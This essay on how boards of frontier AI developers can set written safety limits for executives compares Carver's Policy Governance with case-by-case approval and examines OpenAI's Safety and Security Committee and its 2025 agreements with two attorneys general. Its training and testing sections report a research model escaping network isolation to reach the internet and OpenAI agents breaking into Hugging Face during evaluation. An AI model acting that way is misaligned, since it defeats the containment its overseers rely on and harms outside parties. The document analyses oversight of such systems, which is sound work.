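# How boards of AI labs bind executives to safety limits without managing operations

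## What a board decides and what it leaves to executives

A board of directors holds final authority over a company and answers for its conduct. Most directors work part-time. They meet several times a year, read what management sends them beforehand, and appoint a chief executive, who runs the company day to day with a full-time staff. At a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, that staff decides whether a training run continues overnight, which computers a model can reach during testing, and when customers get access to it. The directors answer for these decisions too, although they know far less about them than the people who make them.

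On company boards in general, directors spend far less time on a company than its executives do. The executive search firm Spencer Stuart found that directors spent an average of 278 hours a year on their most complex board, including preparation and travel. The average was 321 hours for directors of public companies and 150 for those of private companies, while a full-time executive works perhaps 2,000. More hours would help only up to a point, because a director who spends most of the week inside a company begins to resemble one of its managers, and the board loses the outside view it was meant to supply. NACD, an American association of company directors, reported that the yearly commitment of independent directors had grown from under 250 hours to over 300 in a decade, and cautioned that it could not grow much further without raising questions about their independence.

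### The legal roles

The usual starting point is the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated. Under section 141(a) of the state's *General Corporation Law*, the business and affairs of a corporation "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The words "or under the direction of" allow a board to delegate the running of the company, but the board keeps final responsibility. The quoted wording does not specify how much direction is enough.

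The officers run the company. They are the chief executive, the finance chief and others whose titles and duties are set out in the bylaws or a board resolution. "Executives" here means the senior officers. One person can be both an officer and a director, as when a chief executive sits on the board. An independent director has no job at the company and no other tie to it that could bias their judgment, though the exact test depends on the stock exchange or the company's own rules.

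A board can also act through a committee of one or more of its directors. According to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a commentary on the statute, a board may delegate almost all of its authority this way. The main exceptions are changes to the bylaws and matters that the law reserves for a stockholder vote. A committee's powers therefore depend on the resolution or bylaw that grants them. An outsider cannot tell from the name "safety committee" alone whether the committee has the board's full power to stop a project or is only entitled to a briefing.

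Directors are fiduciaries, which the textbook publisher Lumen Learning defines as people who hold power for another's benefit. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's official guide to its company law, describes their duties as loyalty (putting the company's interests before their own) and care (informing themselves properly before deciding). Directors who meet both duties can expect courts to defer to their business judgment. In an ordinary corporation, they owe these duties to the company and its stockholders, not to outsiders whom its products might injure. This is one reason some AI developers have adopted unusual legal structures.

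Delegation means giving someone else the authority to decide while remaining answerable for the result. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. But this reliance is also a weakness, because even an independent director may depend on the chief executive for almost every fact about a model.

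### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

Frontier developers have set out much of what they promise about safety in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities call for which protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists recurring features of these policies, including a timetable for evaluations, conditions for halting development, and some form of internal and external oversight. OpenAI's version is its *Preparedness Framework*, and the wording used here comes from the April 2025 edition. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was preparing another edition.

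A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework demands stronger protections or a halt. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes OpenAI's two thresholds. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the "Critical" level could open new routes. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity because, given suitable tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone guiding the individual steps.

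A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that reduces the risk from a model. For example, OpenAI restricted who could use Astra's advanced cyber features, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. Under the framework, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not it is planned for release.

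A board binds executives to a safety framework only to the extent that it adopts the framework, or parts of it, as rules they may not depart from. Such a rule is a safety limit, a written board policy, meant to prevent harm from AI systems, that names what the chief executive may not do or allow. OpenAI's framework leaves decisions about safeguards to the company's leadership, which accepts or rejects recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders. A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), oversees those decisions.

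### One model from training to release

OpenAI divides a model's life into research (training and testing), internal deployment and external deployment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it stated that a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. Astra went through these stages in 2026. Where little is publicly known about Astra, incidents with other OpenAI models show what can happen at the same stage.

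OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run to that date, using more than 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs), according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Research leaders and executives normally decide when such a run starts, what the model practises on and whether the run continues. Some of these decisions recur constantly during reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI's staff track warning flags from step to step and use them to decide whether to continue or modify the run, according to the company's *How we measure alignment*. Larger decisions belong to the top of the company. In August, after early signs that Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and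 kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Gonzales (2026) in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and did not attribute the delay to any particular incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

A model can cause harm while it is still in training. On 20 September a research model in training at OpenAI used a flaw in the network's address system to get around its isolation and gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. It has since built a control that halts further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. A board cannot convene that quickly, but it can require,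 months earlier, that such a control exist and that somebody have the authority to use it.

In internal testing, safety staff run the tests, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the results, and executives decide what to do next. For Astra, this took several weeks, from a first suspicion in August to the finding of 1 September. Testing can harm outsiders even before a product launches. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI (2026) announced this as a security incident "during model evaluation".

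The behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, so there was time for oversight to work. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that it had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounted. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed similar incidents in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

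**Internal use.** Before the public gets a model, employees may use it for practical work, including building its successor. Executives normally decide whether to allow this too, after the safety review. Staff at OpenAI can give an internal model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, so the possible harms include leaks of confidential data and unauthorised actions. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that it suspended access to one model because limited internal use had revealed failures that earlier tests missed.

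Outsiders see little of internal deployment. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that external oversight of it was limited. A year earlier, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) described its governance as apparently absent, though that judgment now needs some qualification because OpenAI says it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. *AI Behind Closed Doors* also examined definitions of "deploy" and concluded that in most cases the word could cover more than a public or commercial release. A director may therefore be right to read "no deployment without safeguards" as including use by staff, but should ask whether it does.

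**Public release.** OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after classing it as Critical. The release included stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, which *Safety overview* (2026) outlines. Executives also make this decision, but here a board committee has an express power to intervene. Release adds the danger of scale, because criminals, careless customers and hostile governments can all try the model, and its makers no longer know everyone who is using it.

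A safety check at release is worth having, and it can stop a model from shipping. In late September, a day before its annual developers' conference, news came that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. In the same article, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that development had to be safe too but that the bar was "extremely high" when a model ships to users. Refusing to release the model kept it from customers but could not prevent harm during the earlier months of training, testing and internal use. OpenAI appears to have drawn a similar lesson. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published the same week, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation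 before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### Three ways to exert control

A board that wants a say before the release date can direct the work itself. It could choose the dangerous-capability tests, set each model's access rights and order a particular run to stop. Delaware law permits this, since a company may be managed "by" its board. But 150 or 300 hours a year is too little time for this work, and few directors have the technical knowledge. Also, if the directors designed the tests, nobody above the executives is left to judge whether the tests were any good, and an executive who followed instructions can fairly blame the board for a failure.

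Another possibility is to approve decisions one by one. The executives prepare a release or a training run and bring it to the board, or to a committee, before it goes ahead. OpenAI's arrangement comes close. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company announced that its leadership would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a launch until it was satisfied. (A power to delay is somewhat weaker than a requirement of consent. If the committee does nothing, the launch proceeds.)

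Case-by-case approval lets directors judge an actual model with actual test results, without having to foresee the problem a year before. But executives choose what to bring to the board and when, and they tend to bring it late, when the money is spent and the launch date is near. Moving approval earlier means more approvals, because training involves many more decisions than release does, and at some point the board is managing the company. OpenAI's account of its stage reviews illustrates the difficulty. The company says that its determinations "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group and come under the SSC's oversight, so outsiders cannot tell from this account how many reach a director.

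The remaining method is to set limits in advance and check whether executives keep to them. Suppose a board resolved that the chief executive must not allow a frontier model in training to have live internet access, which is already OpenAI's company practice. Executives could choose the means, such as isolated virtual machines or a network cut off at its edge, and change them without asking the board. The board would want regular evidence that the isolation held. The limit would apply between meetings and to training runs the directors had never heard of. Under this rule, executives would have had to report and explain the escape of 20 September as a breach, whether or not it harmed anyone.

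The following sections examine this third method, whose strictest form is John Carver's Policy Governance, and compare it with case-by-case approval. A board can use both. OpenAI's 2024 announcement gave the SSC power over individual launches and the task of approving the company's safety framework, with regular reports to follow. Under case-by-case approval, directors can respond to a danger that no one predicted, but only if somebody brings it to the meeting. A limit applies without a meeting, but it covers only the dangers that the board described in advance, and it protects no one if the board cannot find out that executives have crossed it.

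## Policy Governance: setting ends and limits instead of directing the work

John Carver, an American governance theorist, created Policy Governance, a complete system of board control built around limits set in advance. He taught it with his wife, Miriam Carver. Colleges, school boards and transit agencies use it, and the Carvers have also published sample policies for companies. The International Policy Governance Association's *Policy Governance Source Document*, which both Carvers approved, sets out the system in ten principles. The association is now GOVERN for IMPACT, and its *Policy Governance Principles and Model Consistency Framework* (2025) adds detailed definitions to each principle.

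### Ends, means and the four kinds of policy

A board that uses Policy Governance governs by writing policies in four categories. Ends policies define the results the organisation exists to produce, who should receive them, and what they are worth, either as a cost or as a priority over other results. Executive Limitations policies restrict how the chief executive may pursue those results. Governance Process policies set out how the board will do its own job. Board-Management Delegation policies set out how the board delegates authority to the chief executive and checks its use. These policies replace the mission statement, strategic plan and budget at board level.

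Carver's distinction between ends and means is stricter than the everyday one. GOVERN for IMPACT's *Should the Board Approve CEO Interpretations in Policy Governance* gives the example of a policy that students who speak English as a second language will have the qualifications they need to enter post-secondary education. This is an end because it describes a change for particular people, while the number of language classes is a means. Any decision that is not about results, recipients or worth is about means, even if the organisation depends on it. Carver and Carver (2013), in *Organizational "means"*, give the example of not going broke, which is crucial to survival but is not why any organisation exists. By the same test, a frontier developer's training methods, security and release dates are means.

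In Policy Governance, the board controls both ends and means, but in different ways. *A Carver Policy Governance Guide* says that a consultant who teaches that the board decides ends and the staff decide means has misunderstood the model. The board states ends positively, as results to achieve. It controls the staff's means by naming what the chief executive may not do or allow, and the chief executive is free to do anything else. An Executive Limitation rules out conduct that would be unacceptable even if it worked, such as ignoring fire regulations to meet a college's enrolment target.

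### From broad prohibitions to narrow ones

The board writes the broadest policy in each category first and adds detail one level at a time. For example, the March *Regular Board Meeting Book* (2026) of Oakland Community College, a public college in Michigan, contains a four-level policy on asset protection. The first level says the chief executive "shall not allow assets to be unprotected, inadequately maintained or unnecessarily risked". The second prohibits inadequate insurance against property losses. The third prohibits insuring property for too little or against too few dangers, and the fourth prohibits inadequate cover for stolen or destroyed money. Each level falls within the one above it, so the first should still cover a danger to assets that nobody thought to list.

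The board stops adding detail when it would accept any reasonable interpretation of what it has written. The chief executive then decides, for example, what counts as "inadequate" theft insurance. The Carvers advise boards to write policies for the position, regardless of how the current chief executive would probably read them. A board might trust that person to apply a loose rule strictly, but a successor could apply it loosely without breaking it.

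GOVERN for IMPACT defines an interpretation as an operational definition, with measures and standards the board can use to assess whether the chief executive kept the policy. For the interpretation to count as reasonable, the measures must be objectively verifiable, be relevant to the policy, and represent an appropriate level of fulfilment. Before looking at any results, the directors judge as a body whether a reasonable person could hold the interpretation. If so, they must accept it even if they would have preferred another. If it is not what they intended, they must then tighten the policy for the future.

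### One chief executive, judged on written policy

The board as a whole delegates authority over operations to the chief executive alone. No individual director, including the chair, may give orders to staff, and no committee may duplicate or interfere with the chief executive's job. In return, the chief executive is accountable for the conduct of all staff.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch that executives have decided on, does not fit neatly into Policy Governance. GOVERN for IMPACT allows a board to keep some operational functions as long as this does not obscure what it has delegated. A narrow power over releases might meet that condition, but negotiating safeguards directly with research staff would not.

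The board checks compliance through monitoring reports. Each report contains the chief executive's interpretation of a policy, the reasons for that interpretation, and evidence that the organisation met it. The board decides first whether the interpretation is reasonable and then whether the evidence is sufficient. The year's findings together form the chief executive's performance evaluation. The board may write a new policy in response to a new concern, but it cannot mark the chief executive down for breaking a rule that did not yet exist.

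Oakland Community College's *Monitoring CEO Performance* (2025) gives the board three ways to monitor the chief executive: a report from the executive, an investigation by an independent outsider who reports to the board, and direct inspection by trustees on the board's instruction. The board can use any of them at any time.

Some laws require a board to approve particular decisions itself. The Carvers recommend putting these on a "required approvals" agenda. The chief executive makes the decision and shows that it complies with board policy, and the board then ratifies it, normally without discussion. Oakland's trustees adopted the 2026–27 budget under this heading, though only after a staff presentation, according to the college's *April 21, 2026 Board of Trustees Regular Meeting Minutes*.

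### Why Carver prefers prohibitions

Carver's first reason is that a board that chooses the method loses much of its standing to hold the chief executive responsible for the result. Suppose a college board wants more students to graduate and orders the chief executive to hire twenty tutors. If the graduation rate does not move, the chief executive can point out that the tutors were hired as instructed. If the board had specified only the result and a few forbidden practices, the chief executive would have chosen the method and would be responsible for the failure.

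His other reason is that a list of instructions can never be complete. *Approaches to Documenting the Board's Delegation to the CEO* (Kilmister and Nahkies, 2002) compares several ways of writing the same financial policy. A chief executive can protect an organisation's finances in far more ways than a board can list. When an action isn't on the list, the chief executive cannot tell whether the board disapproved of it or forgot it, so the safe course is to ask. Kilmister and Nahkies had watched many boards spend much of their meetings on such requests and grant almost all of them. They found that most boards, with some help, could list nearly everything they wanted to forbid, even though few could write an adequate description of the chief executive's job.

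Phrasing a policy as prohibitions matters mainly because it changes the default for actions the policy does not mention. The chief executive may need permission for such an action under a list of instructions, but already has it under a list of prohibitions. The phrasing need not change the conduct required. For example, a rule that the chief executive must pay undisputed invoices on time has the same effect as a rule that the chief executive must not leave them unpaid after they fall due.

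A board can also phrase an instruction as a prohibition. GOVERN for IMPACT warns that "shall not fail to" is another form of prescription. A later note to the Kilmister and Nahkies article shows the recommended fix. The board forbids the organisation to operate without adequate safeguards for intellectual property, instead of forbidding the chief executive to fail to protect it. That leaves the choice of safeguards open. But a prohibition worded this way can still dictate the method, as a ban on operating "without weekly audits by an outside firm" would.

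The habit persists in Oakland's policies. Four of the eleven limits in the college's *General Executive Limitations* (2018) forbade the chief executive to "fail to demonstrate professional foresight". Some of the policies the trustees adopted in 2025 still use "neglect to". In March 2026 the trustees also approved a rule on naming rooms after donors. It is listed as a limit, but it sets out how the chief executive must draw up a contract. The chief executive may not name anything unless the donor's agreement includes a minimum gift, a payment schedule, an acceptable format for the sign and several other terms.

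### Reserved matters and risk appetite

Many companies instead use a list of matters reserved to the board. Kilmister and Nahkies also rewrote their invoice rule in this form, so that only the board may defer payment. The chief executive can then pay late with the board's consent, whereas an Executive Limitation forbids late payment unless the board changes the policy. A reserved matter is thus an approval right, a power to require consent before a decision takes effect. It suits large, infrequent decisions, such as buying another company. Using it for weekly decisions would bring back the stream of requests that Carver wanted to end.

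Bank boards approve a risk-appetite statement, which sets out the types and amounts of risk the bank will accept. The statement usually combines general principles with figures, such as a minimum level of capital or the largest loss the bank would tolerate in a severe downturn. Managers translate the figures into limits for each part of the bank and choose their own loans and trades within them. The statement resembles an Executive Limitation, except that a bank makes money by taking risks, so its board has to decide how much risk is worth the return. Carver's limits mostly describe conduct that no return would justify. An AI developer's board may need both kinds of rule, since it can forbid some acts but the company cannot train or release any model at zero risk.

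### A complaints rule at Oakland Community College

In March 2026 Oakland's trustees reviewed a monitoring report on the policy for the treatment of students. The policy's broadest limit bars the chancellor, Oakland's chief executive, from allowing treatment that is unsafe, unfair, disrespectful or unnecessarily intrusive. Item 5, a narrower limit, bars "unfair, inconsistent or untimely handling of student complaints".

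Under the chancellor's interpretation of "untimely," students would receive an immediate acknowledgement and a response from a college representative within 72 hours. The college would also tell them the final decision, which might take longer. The report's justification was that this was consistent with best practice at colleges. Its evidence was a single sentence stating that, on 6 March, the vice chancellor of student services had confirmed that staff followed every step for all complaints received in the past academic year.

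The trustees did not accept this item. They voted unanimously that the college had complied "except for item 5" and asked for additional evidence by May, according to the college's *March 17, 2026 Board of Trustees Regular Meeting Minutes*. Their motion did not challenge the 72 hours, and a log of when each complaint arrived and when somebody answered it could have been enough. The trustees accepted an amended report in April, but that month's minutes don't describe the new evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how much better it was. The trustees have returned at least one other report. The college's July *Board of Trustees Special Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists a planning report that the college resubmitted after feedback in May.

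Elsewhere in the report on students, the evidence matched some interpretations better than others. For campus safety, the college aimed for a score of at least 6 out of 7 in a student survey and got 6.39 in 2025. This is a clear test, though it measures how safe students feel. For information security, one of the interpretation's four conditions was that employees receive training, but it set no target for how many should complete it. The evidence was that 62% had completed the latest course, and the trustees could not say whether that was a pass.

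The trustees' handling of the eyewash stations is more troubling. The chancellor's interpretation called for emergency eyewash and shower facilities wherever they were needed. In the next column, the college reported that it still had work to do to install and update the required stations at all its campuses. The trustees made no exception for this item in March, although they questioned another rule that the college claimed to have kept. The board had recently arranged training in how to assess monitoring reports, but some trustees may not yet have finished it.

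### The unsafe buses

Executives can take delegation to mean that whole subjects are closed to the board. Carver and Carver had heard of a school board that took an interest in a report of unsafe buses, and whose chief executive replied that buses were her territory. They reject that answer. If the board had prohibited unsafe conditions, she might well have been violating its policy, and the board could demand data to find out. She still had to follow the board's policies, and delegation protected her only from interference that had no basis in them.

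The model restricts what the board may do next. The board can ask how the chief executive interprets "unsafe" for a bus, perhaps as failing an annual inspection, and ask for the inspection records. If it doubts the records, it can send an independent mechanic. But it should not choose the repair garage or draw up the maintenance schedule, because it would then share responsibility for the state of the buses. A board member who hears about faulty brakes from a parent cannot order an inspection alone and would have to persuade the board to order one.

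If the board had never prohibited unsafe conditions, it could still adopt that policy immediately, but it could not treat the existing state of the buses as a breach. In practice, most boards using Policy Governance adopt a broad ban on imprudent conduct, which would probably cover faulty brakes. The same reasoning applies to a frontier developer whose board has limited what an AI model may access during training. If a model gets past those limits, an executive cannot refuse to answer the directors' questions on the ground that training is an operational matter.

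### Objections and replies

The Carvers ask boards to stop approving staff documents and to stop spending large amounts of time on reports about what has happened inside the organisation. A common worry is that directors who stop reviewing operations will lose touch with them. Directors may also learn what they need to forbid from those reports.

Supporters reply that monitoring gives a board better information than the usual presentations, because each report must address a specific question. A board can also require updates between reports. Oakland Community College's *Communication and Support to the Board* (2025) forbids the chief executive from leaving the board unaware of any actual or anticipated breach, regardless of the monitoring schedule. It applies the same rule to expected bad press and significant legal settlements.

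This reply depends heavily on the chief executive's candour. Oakland's board reviews the treatment of students only every two years, and its regular schedule relies on the chief executive's own reports for all twelve policies, although an external auditor also examines the accounts. Some executives do admit falling short. Phelan (2026), the president of Jackson College, told its trustees in *Monitoring Report* that he had only partly complied with their policy on asset protection. But a board that relies on such reports cannot detect a breach that the chief executive has missed or concealed unless it sometimes sends somebody else to look.

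The chief executive's power to interpret policies is a bigger problem. The chief executive chooses the measure of success and, under GOVERN for IMPACT's definitions, may change it at any time, even when the report is due. The board can reject an unreasonable measure. Part-time directors can probably tell whether 72 hours is a reasonable time to answer a student, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a particular test reasonably measures a model's ability to attack computer networks.

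Executives can also weaken the broad prohibition at the top of each policy by interpreting it narrowly. Oakland's board wrote that its list of narrower limits should not restrict the opening sentence on the treatment of students, but the chancellor's report treated compliance with the list as full compliance with that sentence. In *Global Executive Constraint (Policy 2.0)* (2025), the chief executive of TheRide, a transit agency in Ann Arbor, Michigan, took a similar approach to the words "prudent" and "ethical". He or she argued that the board should already have identified, in its other limits, all the broad kinds of conduct it would find unacceptable. If a board accepts this reading, its broadest rule no longer serves its main purpose, which is to cover dangers the board failed to foresee.

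Under Policy Governance, the directors can refuse the interpretation or add a more specific limit, but only if they notice the gap. This matters more for AI than for buses, because the directors of a frontier developer cannot draw on decades of accidents when they write their list of limits.

Critics also find the model rigid. A board is supposed to adopt all ten principles or none because, according to the source document, the model is like a clock that will not keep time with a wheel missing. Once a board has chosen the model, the Carvers expect members who dislike it to adapt or resign. The model may also suit small organisations poorly. New Zealand's national body for sport based a governance manual on it in 2004, and *Questioning the application of Policy Governance for small-scale sports clubs* (2016) examined whether the manual was appropriate for small clubs.

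Defenders answer that the principles are flexible. They do not fix the board's size or require committees, and an organisation can follow them without a chief executive. Boundary Management, a website for boards that use the model, hosts a reply to a 2002 journal article by the academics Jeffrey Brudney and Patricia Nobbie. According to the reply, any board can apply the model, and the difficulties peculiar to some boards would exist under any other system. That may be true, but it does not show that the model handles those difficulties as well as the alternatives. Kilmister and Nahkies are less strict than the source document. They think there is no single right way to write a delegation, and they offer milder wording to directors who dislike a page of "must not" statements. The clock analogy cannot establish that written limits stop working when a board adopts them without the other principles.

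### Evidence that the model works

Few researchers have tested whether Policy Governance improves results. Nobbie (2001) studied the model in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Georgia. Carver invited her to his training sessions for boards and chief executives, gave her his published work and encouraged a critical study. He deserves credit for his openness, but her study needs independent replication because she depended so much on the model's inventor for access. The reply on Boundary Management's site also supports the academics' view that the model's use in nonprofit organisations deserves more research.

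The clearest comparison comes second-hand, from Boundary Management's undated answer to the question *What published or unpublished research has been done on the effectiveness of Policy Governance?* Boundary Management knew of only two studies, neither published at the time, and described one without naming it. That study compared boards trained in Policy Governance, boards with traditional training, and boards with no training. The two trained groups were equally effective, and both were more effective than the untrained group.

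Taken at face value, this result supports training boards but gives no reason to prefer Carver's method to a conventional one. It also does not establish that training caused the difference, because well-run boards may be more likely to seek training. The study compared boards on general effectiveness, but safety limits are meant to prevent rare and severe harm. A board could score well for years before anyone discovered whether its limits would prevent such harm.

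## Giving the board authority over safety decisions

Policy Governance assumes a board with full authority over the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have each divided that authority between the company's board and a second body with a public mission, so it is less clear who could impose and enforce a safety limit. Anyone who designs such an arrangement must make four choices.

Authority over safety decisions can be granted in a committee's mandate, a contract or the company's charter. A board can rewrite a mandate at its next meeting, while a contract changes only when both parties agree, and a charter normally changes only after a stockholder vote. It also matters whom the holders of the authority owe duties to, because directors who must weigh investors' returns may allow a risky release that people with a purely public duty would stop. Whoever designs the arrangement must also decide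 whether the holders can only advise executives or can require them to act, and who can remove holders who refuse to agree.

### How OpenAI's committee became independent

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. The committee could make recommendations to the full board but could not block decisions itself. Its members were four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness (OpenAI, 2024). Altman and his staff therefore held six of the nine seats. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

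Two outsiders soon joined. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later, while Altman was still a member, according to OpenAI's announcement of Kolter's appointment.

In September 2024, after the review, the board made the committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay releases. Kolter became its chair. The other members OpenAI named were Nakasone, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. The board set out the committee's authority in a written consent, a resolution that directors adopt by signing instead of meeting.

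The change removed the chief executive from a committee meant to check him, but the committee's authority still came from a board resolution that the board could replace. That authority also depended on the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended that control, leaving the nonprofit's committee with no AI developer to oversee.

### The 2025 agreements with two attorneys general

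OpenAI dropped that plan after the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to keep the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose a revised plan, in return for the commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Under the revised plan, the business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it through special Class N shares. Only the Foundation may appoint the PBC's directors. It may also remove them, although Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, describes that power as non-exclusive. The SSC remained a committee of the Foundation.

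The certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's public benefit corporation requires the board to consider only the mission when it decides safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" in these decisions. The same rule applies to decisions by the Safety and Security Committee.

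Suppose delaying a model would let a rival win several large customers. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that loss against the danger of an early release, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider it. The rule excludes only that reason, so a director could still vote for the early release because the model would help many people, or because the revenue would pay for research that serves the mission. An outsider would find it hard to prove that the director was really thinking of the stockholders. The attorneys general would probably be responsible for enforcing the rule. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity.

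**The approval right.** The memorandum calls for a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. This appears stronger than the 2024 power to delay, because no such action could go ahead without the committee's consent. But the memorandum also describes the right as consistent with practice before the restructuring, when OpenAI spoke publicly only of a power to delay. "Effective" might therefore mean that the committee can block an action if it chooses to, rather than that it must approve each one, and only the contract can show which meaning is correct.

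The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a model's release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, Altman or somebody he designates makes the final decision that a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). If the committee is still worried, however, Altman cannot answer its concerns merely by showing that the model met those thresholds.

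Both agreements mention release, but neither expressly mentions stopping a training run. But the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and a measure to reduce risk could well apply to training. It could also apply to more than one model. Nothing in the memorandum prevents the committee from requiring, as a standing rule, that no frontier model in training have live internet access. Such a rule would fully qualify as a safety limit, and the committee's power to require measures that reduce risk is the clearest public basis for one at OpenAI.

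Kolter may not serve as a director of the PBC, but he can attend all meetings of its board and committees. He receives the information the PBC's directors regularly get, plus any additional information they receive about safety and security. If executives do not tell the directors about an incident, this rule does not entitle Kolter to hear about it either.

These arrangements would be difficult, though not impossible, to undo. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of mission or control, and advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. Most of these duties only require notice, so the attorney general might have to go to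 court to prevent a change. The Foundation's control also lasts only as long as it holds its Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up.

A future stock market listing could put pressure on the arrangement. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

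### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance clause by clause in September. It was written by people from the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, who regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public but gave OpenAI credit where they found evidence of compliance. The review rated the committee's power to halt releases "compliant" because Kolter had testified in court that the committee had formally requested delays of two models. It rated the approval right only "presumed compliant" because OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract, not even whether it was still in force.

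OpenAI had not explained what counts as "safety and security" either. This is the most important gap, because the mission-only rule and the approval right apply only to matters the phrase covers. On other matters, the Foundation's main power over the company is to choose its directors, who may weigh profit as directors ordinarily do.

A narrow definition might cover only the release of models that executives have already classed as dangerous. A broad one might include the internet access of research models, the security budget, or the terms on which the military may use a model. *Not For Private Gain* asked OpenAI whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. The answer would show how OpenAI interprets the phrase in one difficult case.

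The group also wants OpenAI to publish the written consent of September 2024, because the 2025 agreement still relies on it to define the committee's authority. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold parts of these documents, such as details of security procedures, but a definition of which decisions need approval would rarely reveal such details. A natural place to publish that definition would be OpenAI's first annual report on its progress toward the mission, which it also committed to California to produce.

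### The same directors on two boards

Until September 2026, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the board of the PBC, so the other members of the SSC were reviewing decisions made by a company they helped direct. Their duties allowed them to consider investors when they discussed a product's price, but not when they discussed its safeguards.

The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on the difference, but training cannot remove the temptation of profit. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Sharing directors does have some advantages, since they know the business well and the two boards are less likely to issue conflicting orders.

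In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain objected that each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. The memorandum requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent but lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies. Altman was the only director who worked for OpenAI, so the board would meet the requirement if only employees were excluded. Not For Private Gain considered the board potentially noncompliant because of the other directors' business ties.

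Paul Christiano's appointment that September reduced the overlap slightly. He joined the Foundation's board and the SSC, but he is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He was also working for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation said he would recuse himself there from matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

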